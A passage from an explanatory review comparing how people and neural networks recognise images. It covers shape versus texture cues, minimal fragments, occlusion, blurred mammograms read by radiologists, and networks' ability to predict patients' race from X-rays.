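No model in the study chose the coarse structure more than 61% of the time. This looks like a milder form of the old contrast between people and networks. But coarse structure dominates people's choices when this kind of picture is small or far away, so people might have chosen it less often on larger screens.

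Model size made a large difference to whether models chose the object or the printed word when the two conflicted. The smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the object 29% of the time and the largest 97%, so the smallest followed the word more than people do and the largest much less. The models also tended to put nearly all their confidence in one answer, even though the pictures contained good evidence for two.

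Instructions worked well for some cues and badly for others. When the researchers optimised the wording to direct four models to the object or the printed word, the models followed at least 96% of the time. For coarse structure or fine detail, they followed even the best instructions only 48% to 68% of the time. A simple classifier could identify the object and the word almost perfectly from the models' internal data, but its accuracy was at most 72% for the coarse and fine cues. The instructions may have failed because the language model received those cues in a form that was hard to use.

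The researchers then left two models unchanged and trained a small set of extra inputs for their encoders. With these, the models followed the coarse or fine cue 87% to 99% of the time. So the models could use a cue that they had often neglected and that instructions could not reliably get them to use.

Silhouettes remove texture, but to name one, a model must know what the object is called as well as recognise its shape. *BareBones* (2026) describes a test of 327 Pokémon silhouettes that all 26 vision-language models failed. Among models with public weights, 79% of the wrong answers named characters from the first generation of the games, who made up 20% of the test. Human fans also recognise about 70% of that generation and almost none of the later ones. Many of the failures may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the characters as much as difficulty with shape.

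### Preference, reliance and the use of arrangement

A network can favour texture over shape and still recognise objects without texture. Suppose that in an ordinary photograph it gets 3 units of evidence from shape and 4 from texture, and needs at least 2 to recognise the object. When the cues conflict, the network always classifies by texture, so its shape bias is zero. If an experimenter removes the texture, the 3 units from shape are still enough and accuracy doesn't fall.

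Suppose a second network gets the same evidence but needs 6 units. When the cues conflict, it also picks texture every time. But it needs both cues to recognise anything, so removing either one ruins its performance. The two networks have identical preferences, but suppression affects them in opposite ways.

The network's 3 units of shape evidence could come from the small contours of an ear and a paw, wherever they appear, or from the way the parts fit together. An anagram would distinguish these two sources, but a conflict or the loss of texture would not. The distinction would also explain why training on restyled pictures raises shape bias so much and the anagram score so little. If the training mainly reduces the evidence from texture, the network starts to follow the contours in conflicts without getting any better at relating the parts.

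A network that used small contours along with texture, but made little use of the overall arrangement, would produce all three of ResNet-50's results. ResNet-50 chose shape in 22% of conflicts, partly because the hybrids contained so much texture. It lost most of its accuracy when shuffling broke up local contours, and it solved only 17% of the anagrams.

Doshi and colleagues measured how much each of their 86 models relied on the main object rather than the background when classifying photographs. This reliance correlated at 0.76 with the anagram score but only 0.32 with shape bias.

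## Hidden objects and minimal fragments

Shuffling an object's pieces keeps them all in view, but experimenters can also remove pieces by covering part of the object or cropping the picture. Covering leaves the rest of the object and the surrounding scene in place, and tests whether a person or model can still recognize the object. Cropping removes everything outside a small window, and repeated cropping shows how little of the picture is enough for recognition.

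People long seemed able to recognise hidden objects and minimal fragments in a way that networks could not, but part of the difference came from how researchers chose the pictures. The largest models now come close to people at recognising everyday objects from broken outlines. Models still do much worse than people at working out what lies behind a cover or noticing a figure hidden in a scene.

### The smallest recognisable fragment

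Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can still recognise. They started with a whole object, such as an eagle, and made slightly smaller versions by cropping it or lowering its resolution. If at least half the viewers recognised a version, the researchers reduced it again. They stopped when a fragment met that threshold but none of its smaller versions did. About 14,000 people took part online. Each saw only one fragment of any picture, since a larger piece would have given away the smaller ones.

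The researchers measured the effect of one further reduction by the recognition gap:

gap = share who recognise the minimal fragment − share who recognise the reduced version

If 90% of people recognise the fragment and 20% recognise the reduced version, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer vision models of the time, tested on the same fragments. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision depends on features and processes "critical for recognition" that those models didn't use.

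The models' gap was small, however, because they recognised the minimal fragments poorly to begin with and had little accuracy to lose. People could evidently use something in these fragments that the models could not, but the models might still have had equally sharp limits elsewhere.

### Fragments chosen by a model's failures

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the search with a network instead of people. They used BagNet-33, a small-patch network of the kind that failed the anagrams, because it can handle pictures as small as 33 by 33 pixels. At each step, their program kept the reduced version that the network was most likely to classify correctly. It stopped when the network gave the right answer a probability below 0.5 for every smaller version.

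On the photographs from the original study, the network's average gap was 0.99, even though Funke and colleagues used a stricter measure. They compared each minimal fragment with the best of its smaller versions, while the original study used the worst.

The choice of fragments can produce such a reversal. Suppose a person recognises a dog only while its eye is visible, and a model only while its collar is visible. An experimenter crops ten photographs, stopping each time at the cut that makes the person fail. That cut always removes the eye, so the person's gap is 1. In nine photographs, the collar is already gone before that cut or still visible after it, so the model's answer doesn't change. In the tenth, the cut removes the collar as well, so the model's gap is 0.1. If the experimenter had cropped until the model failed, the two gaps could easily have been reversed, although the person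 and the model are equally fragile.

The human gap is an average over many people who fail at slightly different points, which makes the fall more gradual. BagNet-33 is a single network whose probabilities can jump from almost 1 to almost 0, so its gap of 0.99 doesn't mean that it is more fragile than people.

Funke and colleagues did not show the network's fragments to people, but Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) had already run a similar test in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave networks every square of a given size from each photograph and looked for squares where a tiny change switched the answer between right and wrong. Even when the squares' sides were 80% as long as the photograph's shorter side, shrinking the square by two pixels could change whether ResNet was correct for almost 1 square in 50.

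The researchers then showed 40 of these squares and their slightly altered versions to separate groups of 20 people. The table lists the results alongside those of the other two studies.

| Whose failures determined the fragments | People's gap | Networks' gap |
|---|---|---|
| People (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| BagNet-33 (Funke and colleagues) | Not tested | 0.99 |
| Networks (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.56 |

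People and networks each had the larger gap on fragments selected using their own failures. The selection alone could produce this apparent double dissociation, as it did with the eye and the collar, so the result doesn't show that either people or networks are more sensitive to small changes in general.

The results suggest that people and networks depend on different details. If they used the same ones, a cut that stopped one from recognising the object would usually stop the other too, whether people's or networks' failures had guided the search. Srivastava and colleagues also compared where the fragments lay in six of the original photographs. People's minimal fragments were centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, while some of the networks' fragments contained mostly background. The overlap was below 6% in every photograph. That figure is hard to interpret without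 a baseline, because the search with people followed only some of the possible crops, while the search with networks tried every position. Fragments from two groups of people might not have overlapped perfectly either.

So the claim that networks use different features is better supported than the claim that they lack something critical for recognition. Funke and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would imply that people lack something critical, because they respond so weakly to the cuts that make networks fail.

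### Half-hidden objects and interrupted viewing

Choosing the visible parts at random avoids this kind of selection. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, with 325 objects that were animals, chairs, faces, fruits or vehicles. In the main experiment, 21 people saw each picture for 25 to 150 milliseconds and named its category. They were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% of the time when about 10% was, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

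In some trials, a noise pattern immediately replaced the picture. Psychologists use this technique, called backward masking, to limit how long the brain can process an image. Signals take roughly 150 milliseconds to make their first pass through the brain's visual areas, and feedback within and between those areas mostly comes later. A mask should therefore disrupt the feedback more than the first pass.

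The mask made partial objects much harder to recognise, but it affected whole objects only at the shortest viewing times. People therefore seem to need extra processing to recognise an object from scattered parts, and feedback might provide it.

Most image-recognition networks have no such feedback and pass each picture through their layers once. Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features that several networks extracted from whole objects, then tested them on partial ones. The networks did worse than people, and for AlexNet, the researchers' main example, the gap was significant at every visibility level below 40%. People had an advantage, because they have seen partly hidden things all their lives and the researchers had kept partial objects out of the classifiers' training. But people also did well with invented shapes they had never seen partly hidden.

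The researchers then added feedback to one of AlexNet's last layers. The layer describes a picture with 4,096 numbers, written as h, which the network updates repeatedly:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁)

Here t counts the steps, f keeps the numbers within limits, and the weights W make the description of each whole object stable, so that further updates don't change it. The description of a partial object starts some distance from these, and the updates tend to pull it towards one of them. The network classified 57% of the partial objects correctly, significantly more than without feedback. Its pattern of success across objects also became more like people's with more updates. Its accuracy fell from 58% when the researchers fed it the noise mask after 256 steps to 37% when they did so after 2.

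This shows only that feedback could explain the human results. The network also had a stored description of every whole object, whereas the people hadn't seen these particular objects before the experiment. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a network without feedback might perform equally well, since a fixed number of feedback steps is equivalent to a longer series of ordinary layers.

### Large models and broken outlines

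Later work suggests that networks can close much of the gap without added feedback. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of everyday objects into fragments and removed some of them. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise mask, and chose from 12 answers. With 35% of the fragments left, they were right half the time.

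Most networks tested without further training did little better than chance. The researchers gave a larger set of 1,038 networks a simple classifier trained on 120 fragmented pictures. These networks did better, but on average they still fell short of people, even when all the fragments were present. A network's accuracy correlated strongly (0.81) with the size of its original training set. Networks trained on about five billion pictures approached human accuracy, and GPT-4o came very close to it without further training.

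The fragments were either dots or short lines that followed the direction of the outline. Both people and networks did better with the lines, which are easier to join up by eye. The advantage tended to be greater in networks trained on more pictures, so these networks seem to have learned something like the human ability to connect the pieces of a contour. The type of network mattered much less than the amount of data, which counts against the idea that machines need special feedback connections to do this. But larger collections of pictures may also include more drawings or partly hidden objects, so quantity may not be the cause of the greater advantage.

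### The colour of the cover

A network can recognise partly hidden objects about as well as people do and still respond differently from people to whatever covers them. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) used 80 photographs with horizontal bars across them. The bars were black, the colour of the object or the colour of the surrounding scene. People saw a barred picture and then a clear one, for 150 milliseconds each with masks between them, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object.

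| Picture | Accuracy of 165 people |
|---|---|
| No bars | 93.0% |
| Black bars | 87.4% |
| Bars in the object's colour | 87.1% |
| Bars in the scene's colour | 85.5% |

Only the difference between black bars and bars in the scene's colour was statistically significant among the three kinds of bar. Older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black bars and best with bars in the scene's colour. Two of the three transformers, a newer kind of network, resembled people, though the effects were small.

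The sizes of the drops in accuracy aren't comparable, because people chose between two answers and the networks between a thousand. King and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below 75%, which raises the human average. The order of the bar colours by how much they lower accuracy is better evidence, since a harder task wouldn't by itself reverse it. People may see bars that match the scene as gaps in the object, while black bars may add strong edges that disrupt recognition in the older networks.

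Training with one kind of cover doesn't necessarily prepare a network for another. On test pictures covered with patches in the picture's own colours, a small ResNet scored 61.6% after ordinary training and 62.3% after training with black patches. Training with coloured patches raised its score to 65.7%. So the deepfake detector that was trained with blanked-out patches and coped with a black strip over the eyes might have done worse with a skin-coloured strip.

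### Working out what is hidden

A viewer may have to infer what is hidden as well as recognise an object from its visible parts. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this inference in 22 vision-language models, using questions about 1,365 pictures with partly hidden objects. The models did much worse than people, and neither greater size nor step-by-step reasoning closed the gap.

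*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to count objects arranged in a regular pattern that continued behind a cover. The models had trouble counting even when everything was visible, and did worse with the cover. They improved when told where the hidden objects were, so poor counting wasn't the only problem. GPT-4o was among the models that failed, although it had nearly matched people at naming objects from broken outlines.

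More recently, *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, on 12 tasks that can be solved only by combining scattered or disguised parts. People averaged 66% and the best model 30%, but the results differed greatly between tasks. The table shows five of the tasks, with the highest score any model achieved on each.

| Task | People | Highest model score |
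|---|---|---|
| Animals in sparse black-and-white outlines | 71% | 88% |
| Text with some strokes covered | 63% | 78% |
| Animals drawn with typed symbols | 69% | 47% |
| Phrases hidden in a scene | 89% | 18% |
| Animals hidden in a scene | 80% | 5% |

The first two rows are less certain than they look. Only seven people each answered 60 questions, which gives 35 human answers per task. Taking the highest of 11 model scores also favours the models, since the top score may be partly due to luck.

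The choice of pictures favoured people, because the researchers removed those that people couldn't recognise. They kept only 38% of the sparse outlines. As with the minimal fragments, selecting pictures by human performance can exaggerate a human advantage. But it can't easily explain why the best models did so well on the sparse outlines, and it seems unlikely to account for the 75-point gap on hidden animals, where 60% of the pictures remained.

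Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4o recognised 47% of the animals drawn with typed symbols, while GPT-5.5 recognised only 1%. The prompt was for a detailed description and specified only the type of thing to look for, so a model could lose credit by describing the symbols without naming the animal. But when Pu and colleagues gave three models and two of the people the same 60 direct questions, the models still scored 18% to 30%, compared with 67% for the people.

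## Filtered mammograms and chest X-rays

A frequency filter removes one scale of detail, such as all the fine detail, from the whole picture, whereas covering part of an object removes everything in one place. Researchers have used frequency filters on medical scans, where doctors often check a model's judgments.

In one study, blurring mammograms made neural networks worse at judging one type of breast lesion but barely affected radiologists' judgments. This is evidence that radiologists and networks use different cues, though it rests on few cancers. In another study, models could still predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays that had been filtered until radiologists could no longer tell they were X-rays. This shows that scans contain information people can't readily see, but not that diagnostic models use it.

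### What a low-pass filter removes

One can describe any digital picture as a sum of light and dark waves of different lengths. Long waves carry broad differences in brightness, such as a pale mass against darker tissue. Short waves carry fine detail, such as sharp edges and tiny specks. A low-pass filter weakens the short waves, which blurs the picture, and a high-pass filter weakens the long ones.

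Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, used a Gaussian low-pass filter, which weakens waves gradually instead of cutting them off at one length. It multiplies the strength of each wave by

M = exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

D is the wave's frequency, in waves per millimetre of breast, and D₀ sets the severity of the blur. If D₀ is 1, a 2-millimetre wave keeps 88% of its strength, a 1-millimetre wave keeps 61%, and a 0.5-millimetre wave keeps 14%. The researchers used eight severities, expressed as wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 millimetres, plus the unblurred original.

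The researchers chose blur because they could define exactly what information it removes. Switching to another hospital's scans would be more realistic, but it would be unclear what information had changed. Blur also occurs in practice when a patient moves during the scan.

The study compared two groups of lesions, microcalcifications and soft-tissue lesions. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft-tissue lesions include masses, dense areas that appear in only one breast, and places where thin lines radiate from distorted tissue. Radiologists have to look at more of the image to judge these. Blur makes the specks fade, but it mostly softens the border of a mass and leaves the interior bright.

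### Ten radiologists and nine levels of blur

Ten radiologists read the same 720 screening exams. Each exam contained at least four pictures, two views of each breast, and the radiologists decided whether each breast had a malignant lesion. The researchers picked one of the nine levels at random for each pairing of exam and radiologist. No radiologist read an exam twice, because remembering a sharper version could have influenced the second answer.

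Networks have no such memory, so the researchers ran five of them on every exam at every level. That gave 32,400 exam readings, compared with 7,200 from the radiologists. The five networks shared a design but started training from different random values. The researchers then repeated the work with a second design and reached the same conclusions. One design zooms in on suspicious areas and the other combines several pictures from the same exam, both of which radiologists also do.

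The radiologists' data had gaps, because each of them saw each exam at only one level. If they happened to get easier cases at one level, a simple average would make that level look harmless. Makino and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the answers:

P(reader answers "malignant") = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The four terms are:

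- b, how readily readers call lesions of this group malignant;
- μ, how suspicious this particular case looks;
- γ, the effect of this level of blur on this group of lesions;
- ν, this reader's own tendency with this group of lesions.

If γ is −1, for example, blur lowers a 50% chance of answering "malignant" to 27%, and a 90% chance to 77%. The fitted model estimates γ separately from the other three terms and predicts how each radiologist would have answered at the levels they didn't see.

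The researchers measured two outcomes, confidence and separability. Confidence is γ itself, which shows how far blur pushes readers away from answering "malignant", whether or not that answer is correct. Separability is how much the answers differ between malignant and non-malignant cases, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). A reader who becomes a little more reluctant to call anything malignant loses confidence but may still separate the cases just as well, so separability reflects a drop in performance more closely.

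The model uses a single blur term for malignant and benign lesions in the same group, so it could miss an effect that made readers less suspicious of malignant lesions and more suspicious of benign ones.

### The difference on soft-tissue lesions

The table shows what blur did to separability. The last column describes networks that the researchers trained as well as tested on blurred pictures.

| | Radiologists | Networks | Networks trained on blur |
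|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | Worse | Worse | Worse, mainly at severe levels |
| Soft-tissue lesions | Almost unchanged | Worse | Almost unchanged |

Filtering made both radiologists and networks worse at judging microcalcifications. Radiologists' performance declined steadily at the milder levels of filtering and then levelled off, while the networks' performance declined only at the severe levels.

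In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) took this as a sign that the two used different fine detail. The published version leaves the question open, which seems right. The curves could differ in shape even if both readers relied on the same specks, because they might stop detecting them at different levels of blur, for instance if one reader is better at picking out faint specks.

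For soft-tissue lesions, the networks' confidence and separability both fell, while the radiologists' hardly changed. Makino and colleagues conclude that people and networks use different features to detect these lesions. They suggest that networks' tendency to rely on texture, seen in object recognition, may contribute to the difference.

One objection is that the radiologists may not have noticed the blur. Earlier research found that radiologists can see blur from about 0.4 millimetres of simulated movement, and three of the eight severities were below that. Leaving those three out didn't change the conclusions.

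The small number of cancers is a more serious limit. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 were malignant, and only 30 of those counted as soft-tissue cases. Ten radiologists read each case once, at levels chosen at random, so there were about 33 readings of malignant soft-tissue lesions per level (30 × 10 / 9). With so few readings, the detection rate at each level has a standard error of up to about 9 percentage points. Blur could therefore have made the radiologists miss a fair number of cancers at any one level without a clear effect in the results. Their steady performance across all eight levels is reassuring, but "almost unchanged" is still a rough estimate.

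The networks gave many more answers, but these covered the same 30 cancers, and blur might affect the results differently for another 30. As in the deepfake study, the researchers also tested the change in people and the change in the networks separately, instead of testing whether the two changes differed.

### How merging the lesions hides the difference

When Makino and colleagues merged the two groups of lesions, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur. An example with invented numbers shows how merging can have this effect.

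| Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Radiologists | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | 20 | 10 |
| Soft-tissue lesions | 0 | 10 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 10 | 10 |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the two respond alike, although they differ on both kinds of lesion.

The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, the name for patterns within groups that disappear or reverse in the combined data. This is the milder form, since the difference disappeared but didn't reverse. A complete reversal can't happen with simple averages if both sides judge the same cases, because networks that lose more accuracy than the radiologists on every kind of lesion also lose more overall.

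A reversal can occur when radiologists and networks judge different mixtures of cases. Suppose blur lowers radiologists' scores by 20 points on microcalcifications and not at all on soft-tissue lesions, while it lowers networks' scores by 25 and 5 points. If 80% of the radiologists' cases are microcalcifications but only 20% of the networks' cases are, the average drops are 16 points for radiologists and 9 for networks. The networks then look more robust, even though blur hurts them more on both kinds of case. Comparing a human drop from one collection with a model's drop from another risks this error.

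Splitting the cases also leaves fewer in each group. The researchers wanted to separate masses from the other soft-tissue lesions, but the 30 cancers were too few to divide further. Choosing the groups takes medical knowledge, because a difference may show up only if the split matches how doctors make the diagnosis.

### Blurring inside and outside the suspicious regions

To locate the fine detail the networks used, the researchers asked seven radiologists to read 120 unblurred exams, including all the malignant ones. In breasts they judged malignant, the radiologists drew up to three boxes per picture around the most suspicious areas. The researchers then blurred the area inside the boxes, the area outside them or the whole picture, and ran the original networks on each version.

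For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes lowered separability about as much as mild blur everywhere. At that scale, the networks seem to have relied mainly on the areas that radiologists found suspicious. As the blur became severe, separability eventually stopped falling when the inside was blurred but kept falling when the outside was.

For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the suspicious area did about as much harm as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the area itself did less. Makino and colleagues infer that the networks used fine detail scattered across the breast. If so, a radiologist who checked only the suspicious area would often miss the evidence the network used.

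This inference needs some caution because blurring the area outside the boxes changes far more of the picture than blurring the area inside them. Each box measured roughly 250 by 250 pixels, so three of them cover fewer than 200,000 pixels of a picture that usually has several million. Blurring the outside also leaves sharp patches in a blurred breast, and the networks were not trained on such images. Blurring boxes of the same size in random places would have been a useful control.

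The boxes also show only what the radiologists found most suspicious, which isn't everything they used. For example, a radiologist has to look at both breasts to notice that a dense area appears in only one.

### Retraining as a control

The original networks had trained only on sharp mammograms. They might have failed on blurred ones because blur destroyed information they needed, or because blurred pictures were unfamiliar. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers trained new networks on pictures with the same blur as the test pictures.

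On microcalcifications, the retrained networks still got worse when the blur was severe. Blur had removed information that retraining couldn't replace, as one would expect with such tiny specks. On soft-tissue lesions, the retrained networks separated malignant from non-malignant cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp pictures. The blurred pictures therefore still contained enough evidence for a network to learn from.

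So the original networks depended on fine detail that the task didn't require. Retraining doesn't show what that detail was, or whether the networks treated it as a sign of cancer. They may also have relied on coarse features that they could no longer recognise without the sharp edges around them.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Makino and colleagues suspected that the networks relied on the borders of soft-tissue lesions and the radiologists on the bright interiors. They left this guess out of the published version. It would explain the results, because blur softens a border without dimming the interior. Dense breast tissue often hides the borders, so if the guess is right, the networks might do worse in a clinic where more patients have dense breasts. The researchers didn't test the guess, although comparing the networks on dense and less dense breasts would have been a natural first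 step.

The earlier version also called the fine detail the networks relied on "spurious", a word the published version doesn't use to describe its findings. The change is an improvement, because a feature that radiologists can do without isn't necessarily misleading. Some of the fine detail might be a real sign of disease that radiologists have never learned to look for.

Retraining also makes it less clear which networks to compare with people. Radiologists have spent their careers on sharp mammograms, and the researchers couldn't practically retrain them on blurred ones. Makino and colleagues write that their main conclusions hold with either kind of network. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which the dissociation in separability on soft-tissue lesions largely disappears with retrained networks. The original networks are the right comparison for learning what a network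 trained in the ordinary way relies on, while the retrained ones test whether networks must rely on fine detail at all.

### Predicting race from scans

People checking a model can sometimes see a bad cue it uses once they know to look for it. Makino and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier, approved for use in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink markings with melanoma. A doctor who reviewed its false alarms might well notice the ink, but this kind of review wouldn't reveal a cue that people can't see.

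Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found at least one candidate cue in scans. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a biological one. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a racial group than to a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

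The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also did well on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training pictures, so a quirk of one hospital's equipment is unlikely to explain the scores.

More ordinary explanations didn't account for the scores either. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and from the patient's diagnoses at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. When the researchers capped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, networks still reached about 0.95. However, a network trained on data with equal rates of disease across groups scored only 0.75. That is still well above guessing, and a smaller training set might explain the drop, but disease could also have played a part.

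### What survived filtering, noise and cropping

The researchers then altered chest X-rays in many ways to find where the information was. A low-pass filter deleted all detail finer than a cutoff, and networks did well until the cutoff fell to about 10 on the researchers' scale, where higher numbers mean finer detail. By then, the pictures were badly blurred. Networks also did well when a high-pass filter deleted everything coarser than 100, although no anatomy was visible in the pictures.

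*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, gives more detailed figures. The table shows how well networks distinguished White patients from the others.

| Version of the X-ray | Trained on that version? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Yes | 0.94 |
| Only coarse detail (10 to 25) | Yes | 0.86 |
| Only finer detail (100 to 125) | Yes | 0.84 |
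| Only the finest band tested (125 to 150) | Yes | 0.75 |
| Shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels | Yes | 0.72 |
| Shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63 |
| Only the top left ninth | Yes | 0.87 |
| Only the bottom middle ninth | Yes | 0.60 |
| Noise added | No | 0.70 |
| Blurred | No | 0.62 |

Networks could identify race from coarse or fine detail alone, and removing any one ninth of the picture made little difference. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that developers would find it very hard to remove information about race from a scan while keeping it useful for diagnosis.

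The paper slightly overstates the effect of cropping when it says that one ninth of the picture is usually enough for almost the same performance as the whole. That roughly fits the top three squares, which scored 0.87 or 0.88, but the middle three scored about 0.81 and the bottom three 0.60 to 0.75.

For most rows of the table, the researchers trained a new network on the altered pictures (see the middle column), as Makino and colleagues did for their control. A high score in those rows shows that a network can learn to use the remaining detail, but not that a network trained on ordinary X-rays relies on it.

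In the last two rows, the network had learned only from unaltered X-rays, and its performance fell much further. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the text of both versions gives higher scores for noise (0.74 to 0.80) and blur (0.64 to 0.72) than the table does. Either way, performance dropped sharply when only the test images were blurred, while networks trained on images without fine detail did well. The same happened with soft-tissue lesions on mammograms. The comparison may not be exact, because the researchers don't report how strong the blur was.

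### Whether people can see it

Gichoya and colleagues ran no experiment with human readers. They report that radiologists generally believe one can't identify race from a scan. They also mention that it wasn't clear to the co-authors and radiologists that the high-pass pictures were X-rays at all. This is believable, but they didn't measure it.

A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), did test people, but only on unfiltered scans. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, looked at 480 chest X-rays from equal numbers of patients of each sex, age group and race. They were fairly good at judging sex, much worse at judging age, and barely better than guessing at judging race.

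The researchers compared them with CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. They left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal description of each picture. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients.

The comparison favours the model in one respect, because the classifier learned from X-rays labelled with the patient's race, while the radiologists had no practice or feedback. Five minutes of training made people noticeably better at spotting synthetic faces, and nobody has shown that radiologists couldn't learn something about race from labelled X-rays. The X-ray study does show that experienced radiologists don't normally see this information, which is what matters for everyday checking.

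Filtering the scans for people also wouldn't add much, since a perturbation can't lower a score that is already close to guessing. Here, people and models already differ on unaltered scans.

Suppose a diagnostic model missed more cases of pneumonia in Black patients. A radiologist who reviewed its X-rays one by one might find the missed cases but couldn't tell from the images what the patients had in common. A hospital that records patients' race could find the pattern by comparing error rates between groups, even without knowing which cue caused it.

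### Whether diagnostic models use it

Gichoya and colleagues trained most of their networks to predict race. In the earlier version, they also took a network trained to detect disease, left its internal features unchanged and trained only a new last layer to predict race. It scored 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the group. The disease-detection network had therefore learned information related to race without being trained to.

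The published paper says that AI models "appear to make use of" their ability to read race to produce different outcomes for racial groups. But it acknowledges that the study established no new disparities, and it cites other research as evidence that disparities exist. The ability to read race and the unequal outcomes could have separate causes.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why reading race from a network's features isn't enough. Suppose a network describes each scan with two unrelated numbers, x₁ and x₂, that vary equally. The diagnosis might depend on their sum and race on their difference:

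disease score = x₁ + x₂

race score = x₁ − x₂

Anyone who has both numbers can calculate the race score, but knowing it doesn't help predict the disease score, so the diagnosis doesn't use race. A new last layer trained to predict race would still do so very well, because it would learn to subtract the numbers instead of adding them.

Glocker and colleagues also found that part of the difference in error rates between racial groups came from the makeup of the test data. In one large collection, 27% of the scans of White patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of the scans of Black patients, and Black patients were younger on average. When the researchers resampled the test scans to even out such differences, the gaps in error rates shrank but didn't disappear.

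Another approach is to train many models and check whether those that contain more information about a group also perform less equally across groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes this method and applies it to chest X-rays and skin conditions. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied it to 3,456 models trained on one collection of chest X-rays. For models detecting fluid around the lungs, how well race could be predicted from a model had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap in missed cases between racial groups. The equivalent correlation for age was 0.82 for models predicting that nothing was wrong.

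They conclude that diagnostic models use such information as a shortcut. The correlations alone can't establish this, because the training settings that led a model to pick up more about race may also have widened the gap in some other way. Training methods that discourage the use of group information provide somewhat better evidence, since they closed much of the gap with little loss of overall accuracy. But the gains often didn't carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on new data.

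The most direct test removes the information and measures what happens to the diagnosis. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with six ready-made image models and 230,697 X-rays. They didn't alter the X-rays. Instead, they took each model's numerical description of a picture, X, and subtracted the part that one could predict from a patient characteristic a:

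X̃ = X − X̂(a)

They then trained a simple classifier on what was left and measured how far its AUC for ten chest findings fell. This applies cue suppression inside the model instead of to the image.

| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the model | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

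Race was easier to identify from the chest X-rays than heart failure, but removing it reduced the classifier's performance less than a tenth as much. This makes sense because heart failure changes the chest in ways that overlap with the findings the classifier had to detect.

Diagnostic performance differed between racial groups by about as much after race was removed as before. The average gap in AUC between the best and worst of four groups was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in CheXzero, the model that had outperformed the three radiologists at judging race. They suggest that the gaps come mainly from differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they look. Random variation in the smaller groups probably adds to the gaps.

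This is good evidence that simple classifiers built on these models barely use race in the form the researchers removed. The subtraction removed only the linear part, though, and a more flexible network could still recover race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. The researchers partly addressed this by using a more flexible removal method. Race again mattered little, but a small effect remained.

Kim and colleagues also left the six models unchanged, while Yang and colleagues trained entire networks to diagnose disease, as hospital developers often do. That training could strengthen a shortcut that a ready-made model contains but doesn't use, so both findings may be correct.

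No standard test can yet establish whether a particular model relies on shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), a collection of 13 methods for detecting shortcuts in medical image models, uses agreement between methods because none is reliable in every situation. Three of the 13 falsely detected a shortcut every time on data that contained none.

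## Distorted photographs and whether people and models fail on the same ones

Radiologists and networks seemed equally sensitive to blur until Makino and colleagues analyzed two kinds of lesion separately. An average over a single kind of picture can also hide a difference. If noise lowers both a person's accuracy and a model's from 95% to 80%, the two may still be failing on entirely different photographs.

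It is useful to compare failures on individual photographs because a distortion destroys a given cue in some photographs and leaves it intact in others. A person and a model that rely on the same cue should therefore tend to fail on the same photographs.

### Measuring shared errors

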